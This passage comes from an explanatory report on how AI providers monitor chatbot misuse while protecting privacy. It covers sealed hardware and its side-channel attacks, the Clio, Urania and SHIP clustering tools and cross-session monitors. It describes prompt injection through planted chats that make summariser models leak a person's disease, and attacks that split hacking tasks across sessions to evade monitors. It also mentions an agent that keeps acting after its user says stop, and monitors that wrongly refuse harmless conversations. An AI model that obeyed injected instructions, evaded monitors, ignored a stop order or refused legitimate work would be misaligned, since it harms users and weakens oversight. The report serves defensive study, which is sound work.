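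Computing power is a tighter limit than privacy. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters handled about five requests a minute on a sealed CPU and 37 times as many on a sealed Nvidia H20 GPU. At those speeds, labelling one conversation from each of 100 million users within a day would take about 14,000 CPU servers or 380 GPUs, though the real numbers may be lower because labels are short. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that sealing Nvidia's H100 GPU adds an overhead of only 4 to 8%, but nobody has measured this properly for the largest models. Google plans to use GPUs and its own AI chips, which would make models with more than 20 billion parameters practical. Larger models should produce fewer false positives than a classifier that fits on a phone, but someone still has to read some conversations to find out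 how many.

### What outsiders can check

Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs. Anyone can build the programs from this code and compare the results with the fingerprints in the log. Together with attestation, this ties the program that handles an upload to code that outsiders can read. But the phone checks only that the log contains a policy, not whether the policy is acceptable, so a policy that sent raw transcripts to Google would presumably work until someone noticed it in the log and objected.

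Users also have to trust the chip maker. AMD's hardware signs the attestations for Recorder, and Google's design assumes that AMD and Google don't collude. If AMD gave Google a valid signing key, Google could pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed one.

Nobody outside Google can verify how long it keeps the data. The key service erases each upload's key after a set time, which makes any stored copy unreadable, but the service gets the time from Google's servers. Google has a good reason to keep the clock accurate, because setting it far back would make new keys look expired and stop phones from uploading, while setting it far forward would erase the keys to existing uploads. But a provider willing to give up new uploads could presumably stop the clock and keep the old keys. The key service would still release them only to approved programs, but the old text would remain exposed to any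 flaw later found in the hardware.

### Watching a sealed program from outside

A TEE encrypts a program's memory, but the program still shares processor caches and other hardware with the operator's software. The operator can't read the memory but may see which parts the program uses and when, a kind of leak called a *side channel*. AMD and Intel exclude several side channels from the protections they promise for their TEEs, and leave software developers to deal with them.

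In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Google, examined the code that Gboard uses to find new words. Their attacker controls the hypervisor, the server software that runs the sealed virtual machine, and can submit fake uploads. Suppose the attacker knows that someone's phone will report one of two websites, and adds 99 fake reports of the first. If the phone also reports the first site, the program has one entry to process. Otherwise it has two, and the extra step changes its pattern of memory use. In a simplified version of the code, this pattern revealed the correct site every time. Google's own code showed the same kind of difference in memory use.

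In a harder test with 1,000 possible websites, the attacker could always tell whether the report named one of 301 sites that might reveal someone's language or location. The attacker did less well at identifying the exact site, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues added an average of about 200 dummy entries to hide the real number. This protected the final stage of the program, but the attacker could still learn the answer from detailed memory use at an earlier stage.

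*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) recovered the text of prompts from Intel's TEE. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program looks up each word or word fragment in a table, and different words lead to different places in memory. An operator who controls the host software can follow these lookups and rebuild the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) reports that the reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the originals across several families of models. The attack doesn't require physical access to the server, and sealing the GPU doesn't prevent it, because the lookups happen on the CPU before the model runs.

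Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), points out that software inside the TEE can prevent this leak. Hornetz and colleagues built such a fix, a table with the same pattern of memory use for every word, and found the slowdown acceptable. Intel had also blocked attacks that run a sealed program one instruction at a time to watch it closely, but *TDXploit* revived them by predicting how Intel's defence would behave.

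*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed from which an AMD server chip derives its attestation key. Anyone with that seed could in principle sign a false statement about what the chip was running.

Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in Private Processing, Meta's sealed system for WhatsApp's AI features. The server loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken the program's fingerprint, so an insider could have used the file to run malicious code and still pass attestation. The attestation also carried no proof that it was recent, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its attestation and keys on a fake server indefinitely. Before launch,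 Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

None of these attacks would let a curious employee browse conversations at will. But the side-channel attacks require control of the host software, which a provider running its own servers already has. TEEs therefore protect users better against careless staff and ordinary thieves than against a provider determined to read their conversations. Google's one-message aggregation protocol reduces this risk by keeping reports encrypted even inside the TEE, but it can only add up numbers, so it can't support analysis by a language model, which has to read the text.

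### Chatbots that run in sealed hardware

Recorder's transcripts start on the phone, but a cloud chatbot's server has to read each prompt to answer it. If the chatbot runs on an ordinary server, the provider can still read the prompt there, even if the monitoring runs in sealed hardware. Apple, Meta and Google now offer services that run the AI model itself in sealed hardware, but doing so also removes the logs that most misuse monitoring depends on.

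Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced its extension to Google's data centres, using Intel TEEs and Nvidia GPUs. Apple says it doesn't rely on the TEE alone to prevent side-channel attacks, and also applies its transparency and access rules to the software outside the TEE. The system's core requirements include keeping no user data after a request, giving staff no special access and making it impossible to target a particular user. These requirements don't include misuse monitoring, and they rule out the usual combination of stored logs and human review.

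WhatsApp's Private Processing checks content. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) mentions "integrity models" inside the TEE, which presumably check whether a request is harmful. Meta designed the system so that the company can't see these models' results or infer them from the amount of data passing between the programs. The system exports numerical counters, which could in principle include the total number of refused requests, though exporting that total would be hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to keep the results hidden from itself.

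Meta uses the same system for Incognito Chat, a mode for temporary conversations with its chatbot, which it began rolling out in May 2026. According to Good Morning America, WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the chatbot steers users towards helpful information, then refuses, and may eventually stop interacting with them. Locking the phone or closing the app ends the session and removes its context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. A user could presumably then start again with different wording.

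Some text leaves WhatsApp's sealed servers. If the chatbot needs to search the web, it sends Meta and a search company up to five readable queries per prompt, each at most 100 characters. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can turn searches off. A query might reveal that someone is looking for a bank's customer-service address, but not that they want to impersonate the bank.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on users' devices. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a separate server checks the device and issues an anonymous token, which lets Google limit use without attaching an identity to the request. The system discards prompts when the session ends. Google gets any usage statistics through the same kind of sealed analysis as Recorder's, so it could count a type of misuse without reading conversations. The document describes monitoring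 for cyberattacks on the service, but not for harmful prompts. When Google launched the service in November 2025, outside verification was less complete than for the Recorder system. An auditor had reviewed the design, and Google planned to let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

Anonymous tokens, which WhatsApp also uses, can slow down someone who sends thousands of requests. But they limit the number of requests regardless of content, so 500 requests for phishing emails count the same as 500 for recipes. A filter inside the TEE can stop a single harmful request, and a sealed analysis can measure how common such requests are. Connecting one person's sessions requires some memory of earlier ones, a problem that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing tries to address for business customers. Banning someone for what they typed would require linking the filter's result to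 an account, which these services are designed to prevent.

The lack of records also affects people harmed by a chatbot. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, warned of a lack of accountability for the AI's answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. WhatsApp lets users keep reports of what they sent to Private Processing and what came back, but the feature is off by default. Someone who receives dangerous advice may not have turned it on, and a scammer has no reason to keep such records.

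### Is this still a central store?

Google's Recorder system sends text from the phone to Google's servers, which store encrypted copies, so the storage is central. But if centralising conversations means collecting them where the provider can read and keep them, the system avoids this as long as the hardware remains secure and someone checks the public log.

Google's arrangement should also protect transcripts from a court order better than ordinary encrypted logs do, because somebody usually holds a key to those logs. A court could order Google to preserve the encrypted uploads, but Google has no key to hand over and can't change the policy on transcripts already uploaded. The court could presumably order Google to collect future transcripts under a weaker policy, but phones would accept that policy only after it appeared in the public log, so users would have a chance to find out and turn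 off sharing.

A single hardware flaw could expose many people's conversations at once. A broken classifier on one phone exposes only that phone's owner, but an attacker who got into the key service could read every upload whose key hadn't expired. If a service keeps nothing after a session, the attacker could read only the conversations that arrived during the attack.

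## Discovering harms that nobody listed in advance

Clio, which Anthropic built for Claude and announced in *Clio* (2024), is the best-documented tool for finding misuse that nobody has listed. It was renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio works on conversations that Anthropic already stores in readable form, so it does not avoid a central store. But it gives a good idea of what a provider with full access can discover, which makes it the benchmark for methods with less access.

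### How Clio sorts conversations

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, in one sentence. Another program turns each answer into an embedding. A standard method called *k-means* then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It places k centres among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

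A larger Claude model then reads a sample of the answers in each group, or cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio also sorts the clusters into broader ones, so an analyst can start at "Writing" and work down to "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation, getting web pages to rank high in search results). Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it can put differently worded requests for a phishing email in the same cluster, which a program that counts exact strings under local DP can't do.

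Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a manual check, roughly 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. At that price, a provider could sort one conversation from each of the 100 million users in the running example for about $49,000.

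When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it instructs the models to leave private details out of their answers and descriptions. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Another Claude model then scores each description for privacy and removes any that could identify a person or a small group. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no cluster that reached the analysts contained private information. But these protections don't provide a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues considered difficult to apply to free-form descriptions.

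### What Anthropic found with it

Anthropic removes the minimum cluster size and the auditor when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that staff can link the results of these runs to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised people can see them. Used this way, Clio is ordinary centralised monitoring with restricted access.

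Clustering has caught some harms that a filter on single conversations would have missed. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing search-engine spam. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit roleplay. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from a few accounts and led to people who were reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

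Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks unexpected problems are likely. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and used Clio to look for problems that its testers hadn't foreseen. Before that year's US elections, staff reviewed clusters about politics and voting. Most of the election activity they removed was routine campaigning that Anthropic's rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

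Clio can also find mistakes in existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the safety classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged people asking for help with their CVs or discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. Developers of on-device classifiers struggle to get this kind of evidence about errors in real use. But the comparison treats the Claude model's rating as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

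Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as one extreme case of misuse. Even the 10,000 phishers in the running example could be hard to find, because a sample of one conversation from each of 250,000 users would include only about 25 of them. If the average cluster holds 50 to 150 conversations, those 25 would probably be grouped with a larger number of harmless requests for business emails.

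### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions for Anthropic to run and received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic (2026) reports that it altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study. It shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld details of how users had got around its safeguards. Its Safeguards team also receives clusters that reveal violations.

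The studies showed that results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The partners therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. But WildChat users do more casual and creative writing than Claude users, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

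Misuse is especially easy to exaggerate. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will name a problem even when nothing went wrong. Clio's instructions also favour descriptions that clearly identify harm, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises researchers not to treat cluster sizes as measurements and recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure instead. A provider could use clusters to notice a new scam, then build a classifier to count cases of it.

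Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This should make such links rarer, but it will hide more small clusters from outside researchers.

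### Planting chats to expose someone else's

The Imperial team worked only from finished clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what an attacker could do by adding conversations before Clio ran.

Suppose the attacker wants to know which disease someone has discussed with Claude. They know the person's age, gender and one symptom. They plant chats that resemble the one the person probably had, so that k-means puts them all in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions (*prompt injection*) that get the models writing the summaries to include the disease in the cluster's description, which the attacker can read once the provider publishes it.

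If Clio requires 50 conversations per cluster, the attacker plants 49. The cluster reaches 50 if the target's chat joins it, and otherwise Clio drops it. The minimum size is meant to hide the target among other users, but here the attacker planted all the other conversations, so the cluster's appearance suggests that the target's chat is in it.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio that they had built, not Anthropic's system. They mixed invented medical chats, one at a time, into 1,000 chats from WildChat. The attacker knew which models the copy used, the minimum cluster size and a list of 47 possible diseases. When the copy ran on Qwen models, the attack produced a confident answer for 65 of 100 targets, and 64 of those answers were right. With Claude models, it produced one for only 17, all of them right. A strong language model that guessed the disease from the age, gender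 and symptom alone was right for 22 of the 100.

The attack gets harder as the dataset grows, because other medical chats take up places in the cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease from 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The few answers it still gave were correct. Across four families of models, Clio's auditor didn't flag any of the 163 clusters that had leaked a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. The reasons it gave were often that the descriptions contained no names, and that age and gender were common demographic facts.

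When Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack, the company commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In the threat model it published with the outside studies, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past human review.

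Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside studies create a new kind of attacker, because a researcher, or someone a researcher talks to, could know the design in advance, and the published clusters give that person a reason to act. They also developed a stealthier version of the attack whose output looks like a harmless request for help with a paper. They answer the concern about how many chats the attack requires by pointing out that malicious groups already send Claude millions of messages.

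Sampling makes it much harder to attack a particular person. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400, an attacker would have to plant about 19,600 chats to get 49 into the sample. That is feasible for a network like the one that used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, but the target's own chat would still have only a one-in-400 chance of being sampled. Anthropic's argument is therefore fairly strong for small studies like this. It would be much weaker for a provider that wanted to publish results from a search of all its traffic, since that search would always include the target's chat.

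In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines says he thinks Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic samples conversations and didn't share the data publicly. He objects that Anthropic presented the design itself as protecting privacy, without explaining how much depended on those circumstances. Anthropic now publishes clusters, so one of those circumstances has changed.

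### Urania: a summary the conversations can't dictate

Google researchers have built a system like Clio, but with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the model that writes a cluster's description sees only a short list of keywords, not the conversations or summaries of them.

Urania also begins by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. A differentially private version of k-means then finds the cluster centres, adding enough noise to hide any one conversation's effect on them. The program assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and passes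 the keywords with the highest noisy counts to the model that writes the cluster's description.

A planted chat can still influence which keywords a model picks for that chat. But it can't give instructions to the model that writes the description, and it can change each keyword count by at most one. The guarantee depends only on the noise and the limit of five keywords, so it holds even if the language models fail completely.

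The keyword list must also be safe to publish. Liu and colleagues tried building it from public chats and, separately, from the private conversations, keeping only words that appeared in enough of those conversations. They then compared the topics that Urania and a simplified copy of Clio found in the same public dataset.

| Total ε per conversation | Share of the Clio-like system's topics that Urania covered |
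|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Urania missed more than a quarter of the topics even at ε = 17, which is a very weak formal guarantee. At ε = 5 it missed nearly all of them, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues mainly blame the clustering step, where noise leaves some cluster centres so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

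The surviving descriptions are often vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because broad descriptions are harder to fault. When it scored each system separately, both averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Vagueness is a serious problem for finding misuse, because an investigator couldn't recognise a new scam from the label "Business Communication and Technology". The scam's name also can't appear in the description unless it is on the keyword list.

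Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the output that one sensitive medical conversation was among 100. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the Clio-like system, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is weak evidence for either system, since chance can easily produce a gap of that size in 200 runs.

*CLIOPATRA*, by Annamalai and colleagues, is a tougher test because it gave Urania a keyword list made up of the possible diseases, the worst case for privacy. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise sometimes added a disease that nobody in the cluster had, which made the output unreliable for the attacker. The noise clearly helped at this budget, even though the formal guarantee provides almost no protection there, but at ε = 50 the attack was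 right every time with Qwen models.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images into roughly 800 clusters without looking at an image or a prompt. They report a total ε of at most 0.04, hundreds of times smaller than the ε values in the original tests. A likely reason is random sampling, which strengthens the privacy guarantee because any given conversation probably isn't in the sample. If the sample includes one conversation in 1,000, for example, an ε of 3.7 within the sample becomes about 0.04 overall. The researchers looked for broad uses such as marketing and viral trends, and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so the study provides little evidence about whether Urania would find a rare harm.

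### SHIP: starting from the analyst's questions

Urania assigns each conversation to one cluster, which makes it hard for analysts to see how two features of conversations are related, such as which scams people attempt in which languages. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts with analysts' questions and builds a table to answer them.

A language model first identifies the attributes needed to answer the questions, such as the type of fraud and the language. SHIP then builds a tree of categories for each attribute. At each branch, a model suggests subcategories for the conversations there. The program adds noise to the number of conversations in each subcategory and keeps those whose noisy count is high enough. Another model reads the remaining names and adds other likely categories. If "phishing" and "fake invoices" remain under "fraud", it might add "romance scams". This causes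 no further loss of privacy, because the model works from names that are already safe to publish.

SHIP then sorts the conversations into these categories and produces a synthetic table. The table's rows describe invented conversations, but its counts, including those for important combinations of attributes, are close to the real ones. Analysts can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget.

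Using SHIP's table at ε = 1, a language model correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 45% for the best rival method and 6% for Urania. Across three privacy budgets, SHIP led the best rival by an average of 12.7 percentage points on these questions. On open-ended questions, it led by 9 points on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness. Its score on factual questions was no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, so noise probably isn't the main source of its remaining errors.

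The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it to answer questions given in advance, while Urania is meant for browsing. The reference answers also used a three-level tree of categories, as SHIP does, and Chen and colleagues haven't measured how much this helped SHIP.

SHIP did badly at recovering the complete order of topics in a conversation. In a test with 10,000 invented conversations at ε = 10, the results contained too many short sequences and hardly any long ones. Individual topics were common, but few conversations went through the same long series of topics, so most of those sequences fell below the threshold. This matters for misuse that develops gradually, such as a romance scam that moves from small talk to a personal crisis and then a request for money.

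Chen and colleagues didn't test whether SHIP finds patterns that nobody anticipated. SHIP could reveal a new type of fraud to an analyst who asks about types of fraud, but an analyst who had never thought of dating apps staffed by AI personas probably wouldn't ask the question that exposed them.

### How many people a new harm needs

Urania's private keyword lists and SHIP's categories rely on the same kind of rule, under which the program may publish a new name only if enough people share it. The minimum number of people follows from the definition of differential privacy.

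Suppose a language model gives each user's conversations one label in its own words. The program counts the users with each label and adds noise to the count. It publishes the label only if the result is above a threshold $T$. With Laplace noise, the usual choice for counts, the chance that the noise exceeds a positive number $t$ is

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

Now consider a label that only one person has. Without that person, the label can't appear, because nobody listed it in advance. Its probability is then zero, and multiplying zero by $e^{\varepsilon}$ still gives zero. The definition therefore lets the label appear with a probability of at most δ when the person is present. Their count is 1, so the program publishes the label only if the noise exceeds $T-1$. This gives

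$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon(T-1)}\le\delta$$

and solving for the smallest allowed threshold gives

$$T=1+\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, $T$ is 18.7, so a new harm must involve about 19 users before it is discovered. A similar rule in Urania, which uses whole-number noise, also gives a threshold of 19. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises $T$ only to about 23.

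The threshold doesn't depend on the total number of users. Under local DP, finding an unlisted string among 100 million users requires tens of thousands of people to have it. Here 19 are enough, so the 10,000 misusers in the running example would easily exceed the threshold if the model gave them all the same label.

A harm that begins with five people would almost certainly go unnoticed. The noise would have to exceed 13.7, which happens about once in 1.8 million searches. A better rule wouldn't change this much. Let $q_k$ be the chance of publishing a label that $k$ people share. Each extra person can raise it only to

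$$q_k\le e^{\varepsilon}q_{k-1}+\delta$$

Starting from $q_0=0$ and adding five people gives

$$q_5\le\delta\,\frac{e^{5\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

which is about one in 1.2 million at ε = 1. The guarantee protects five people planning an attack exactly as well as five people with the same rare illness, because it doesn't depend on what the label says.

A larger ε lowers the threshold. At ε = 4, the threshold is about 5.4 and a group of five would have a 9% chance of appearing, but the privacy guarantee would be much weaker.

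The threshold rises quickly if each user can count towards several labels. Someone might use a chatbot for phishing, homework and recipes in the same month. If a user can count towards $k$ labels, the program has to divide both ε and δ by $k$, so the threshold becomes

$$T_k=1+\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\ln\!\left(\frac{k}{2\delta}\right)$$

The table applies this to a harm that starts with five people and doubles every week. The figures leave out the noise in the count and assume a fresh budget for each search.

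| Labels per user | Users needed at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁸ | Weeks until the harm is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 | 98 | 5 |
| 10 | 201 | 6 |
| 20 | 415 | 7 |

A provider that limits each user to one label would find new harms sooner, but only if it kept the right label. A misuser who mostly asks for recipes might be counted only under cooking. Frequent searches also use up the privacy budget. A provider that searches every week with a total ε of 1 for the year has to divide that budget by 52, and a harm then needs about 1,100 users to appear.

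SHIP divides its budget among all attributes and levels of the tree, so five attributes with three levels each make 15 parts. Because SHIP uses normally distributed noise, the threshold grows roughly with the square root of the number of parts, rising about fourfold instead of sixteenfold. But the threshold also starts higher with this noise, at around 35 for ε = 1 if one search uses the whole budget.

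### Searching without a readable store

Clio, Urania and SHIP all start from conversations that the provider can read. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Urania protects what the provider publishes but doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations centrally.

The most direct solution would be to run Urania or SHIP inside sealed hardware and release only the noisy results. The system would have to process the embeddings of many uploads together for clustering, whereas Google's Recorder system labels uploads one at a time. The access policy would also have to cover every noisy step of the search and count them all against one privacy budget.

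The noise would still be necessary if Clio ran in sealed hardware. The hardware wouldn't stop the attack in *CLIOPATRA*, because the attacker reads only the published descriptions.

Phones could also do the clustering without uploading any text, because k-means needs only sums. The server would send the current centres to the phones. Each phone would find the centre nearest to its embedding and add the embedding to that centre's total through secure aggregation. The server would divide each total by the number of phones that added to it to get the new centre, and start another round. Finally, the phones would pick keywords from a fixed list, and the server would learn only the total for each keyword.

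With 500 centres and embeddings of 768 numbers, the size Urania uses, each phone would upload about 2 MB per round, judging by the message sizes in *Willow*. Noise would be the bigger problem. If ten rounds shared an ε of 1, the noise in each centre's total would be roughly as large as the combined embeddings of 500 people. A harm involving 10,000 users could have a centre of its own, but the noise would hide one involving 200. Sealed hardware could use a more efficient clustering method, and wouldn't need phones powerful enough to summarise every conversation.

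Whichever method finds the cluster, someone has to work out whether it is harmful. Anthropic's staff identified the search-spam network by looking into the accounts, since no single conversation broke the rules. A private search would give them a title and an approximate count. They could use the title to write a more specific question and search again, but they couldn't open an example to check the title. If only five users were involved in a harm, the provider would still depend on a filter that happened to catch one of them, or on an outside tip like the one WhatsApp gave OpenAI about the scammers in Cambodia.

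## Finding patterns across sessions when the customer holds the logs

Anthropic's staff needed a record of earlier conversations to compare the accounts in the search-spam network, and a provider doesn't have that record under ZDR. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering business customers a compromise in which the customer stores the conversations and the provider's software searches them for patterns.

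### Why a single request can look harmless

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A single refused prompt may be a clumsy question, but 300 near-copies in an afternoon are unlikely to be innocent. Other attackers split the work into small tasks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers with about thirty targets gave Claude tasks that looked like routine security work. AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. OpenAI mentions an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop, which a monitor can detect only by reading the instruction and the later actions together.

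Weak evidence adds up quickly. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of users are misusers, and that a certain kind of request is $r$ times as likely to come from a misuser as from anyone else. After $k$ independent requests of this kind from the same person, the odds that the person is a misuser are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;r^{k}$$

In the running example, $\pi$ is 1 in 10,000. If $r$ is 3, one such request raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.03%, which wouldn't justify blocking anything. If requests were independent, five would raise it to 2.4% and ten to about 86%. They aren't independent, since a security tester may send all ten in a normal working day. Even so, a reviewer who assesses each request separately will never find a probability above 0.03%.

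### How much reading them together helps

Brown and colleagues measured the benefit on attacks they had built. In these attacks, one AI model receives a hacking exercise, divides it into small jobs that look like ordinary engineering, and gives each job to a more capable model in a separate session. The coordinating model solved none of the exercises with a standard setup, but 37 to 40% when it could delegate this way. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one session at a time caught nearly all attacks that split the work within a single session, but only about 20% of those that spread it across sessions.

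Their own monitor first scores each request for suspicion, as an ordinary monitor would. It then turns the request and its context into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from any account. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The monitor compares each request with the cluster centres instead of every earlier request, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

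| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across sessions | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across sessions | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. At the larger scale, the cross-session monitor could catch 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9% of them to catch as many attacks.

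This is a useful improvement, but far from a solution. At the rates in the last two rows, the cross-session monitor would catch 263 of the running example's 400 operators instead of 220. It would also wrongly refuse about 1.47 million conversations if each harmless user had one. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and harmless users outnumber misusers by 10,000 to 1 in the example, compared with 100 to 1 in the hardest test.

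Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They could scatter an attack across neighbouring clusters by renaming files or changing the vocabulary, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor check several related clusters at once. When the attackers planted fake approvals to mislead the language model that reads the clusters, the monitor still caught them in 528 of 644 sessions. It was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse their favourite wordings even after they switch accounts.

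Brown and colleagues' monitor depends on comparing each request with requests from every other account, so it needs the kind of pool of requests that customers with ZDR have refused to join.

### From 30-day logs to customer-held logs

Anthropic's first approach was to keep all prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, starting on 9 June 2026, even for businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR) with earlier models. By default, no Anthropic employee could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

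Banks, healthcare providers and law firms found they couldn't use the new models on these terms, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains some of their reasons. A company that adds a vendor to store sensitive data has to notify its own customers and change contracts. Some companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so it would be inappropriate for even the most careful Anthropic reviewer to read them.

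On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to monitor patterns without giving up ZDR. Anthropic followed in early September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers, including several of the largest US banks. Both companies had commercial reasons to move quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and is preparing for an expected stock market listing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

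Both systems are now in use, but neither is available to every business. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. Customers need OpenAI's approval and have to set up their own storage. Anthropic opened EFS on 23 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, EFS is in public beta for eligible organisations. They can use it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and it is still to come to Microsoft's Foundry platform.

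In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for internal applications under Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Filters still check each request, but for these customers Anthropic has suspended the cross-session monitoring that it considered necessary in June.

### Following a request through OpenAI's system

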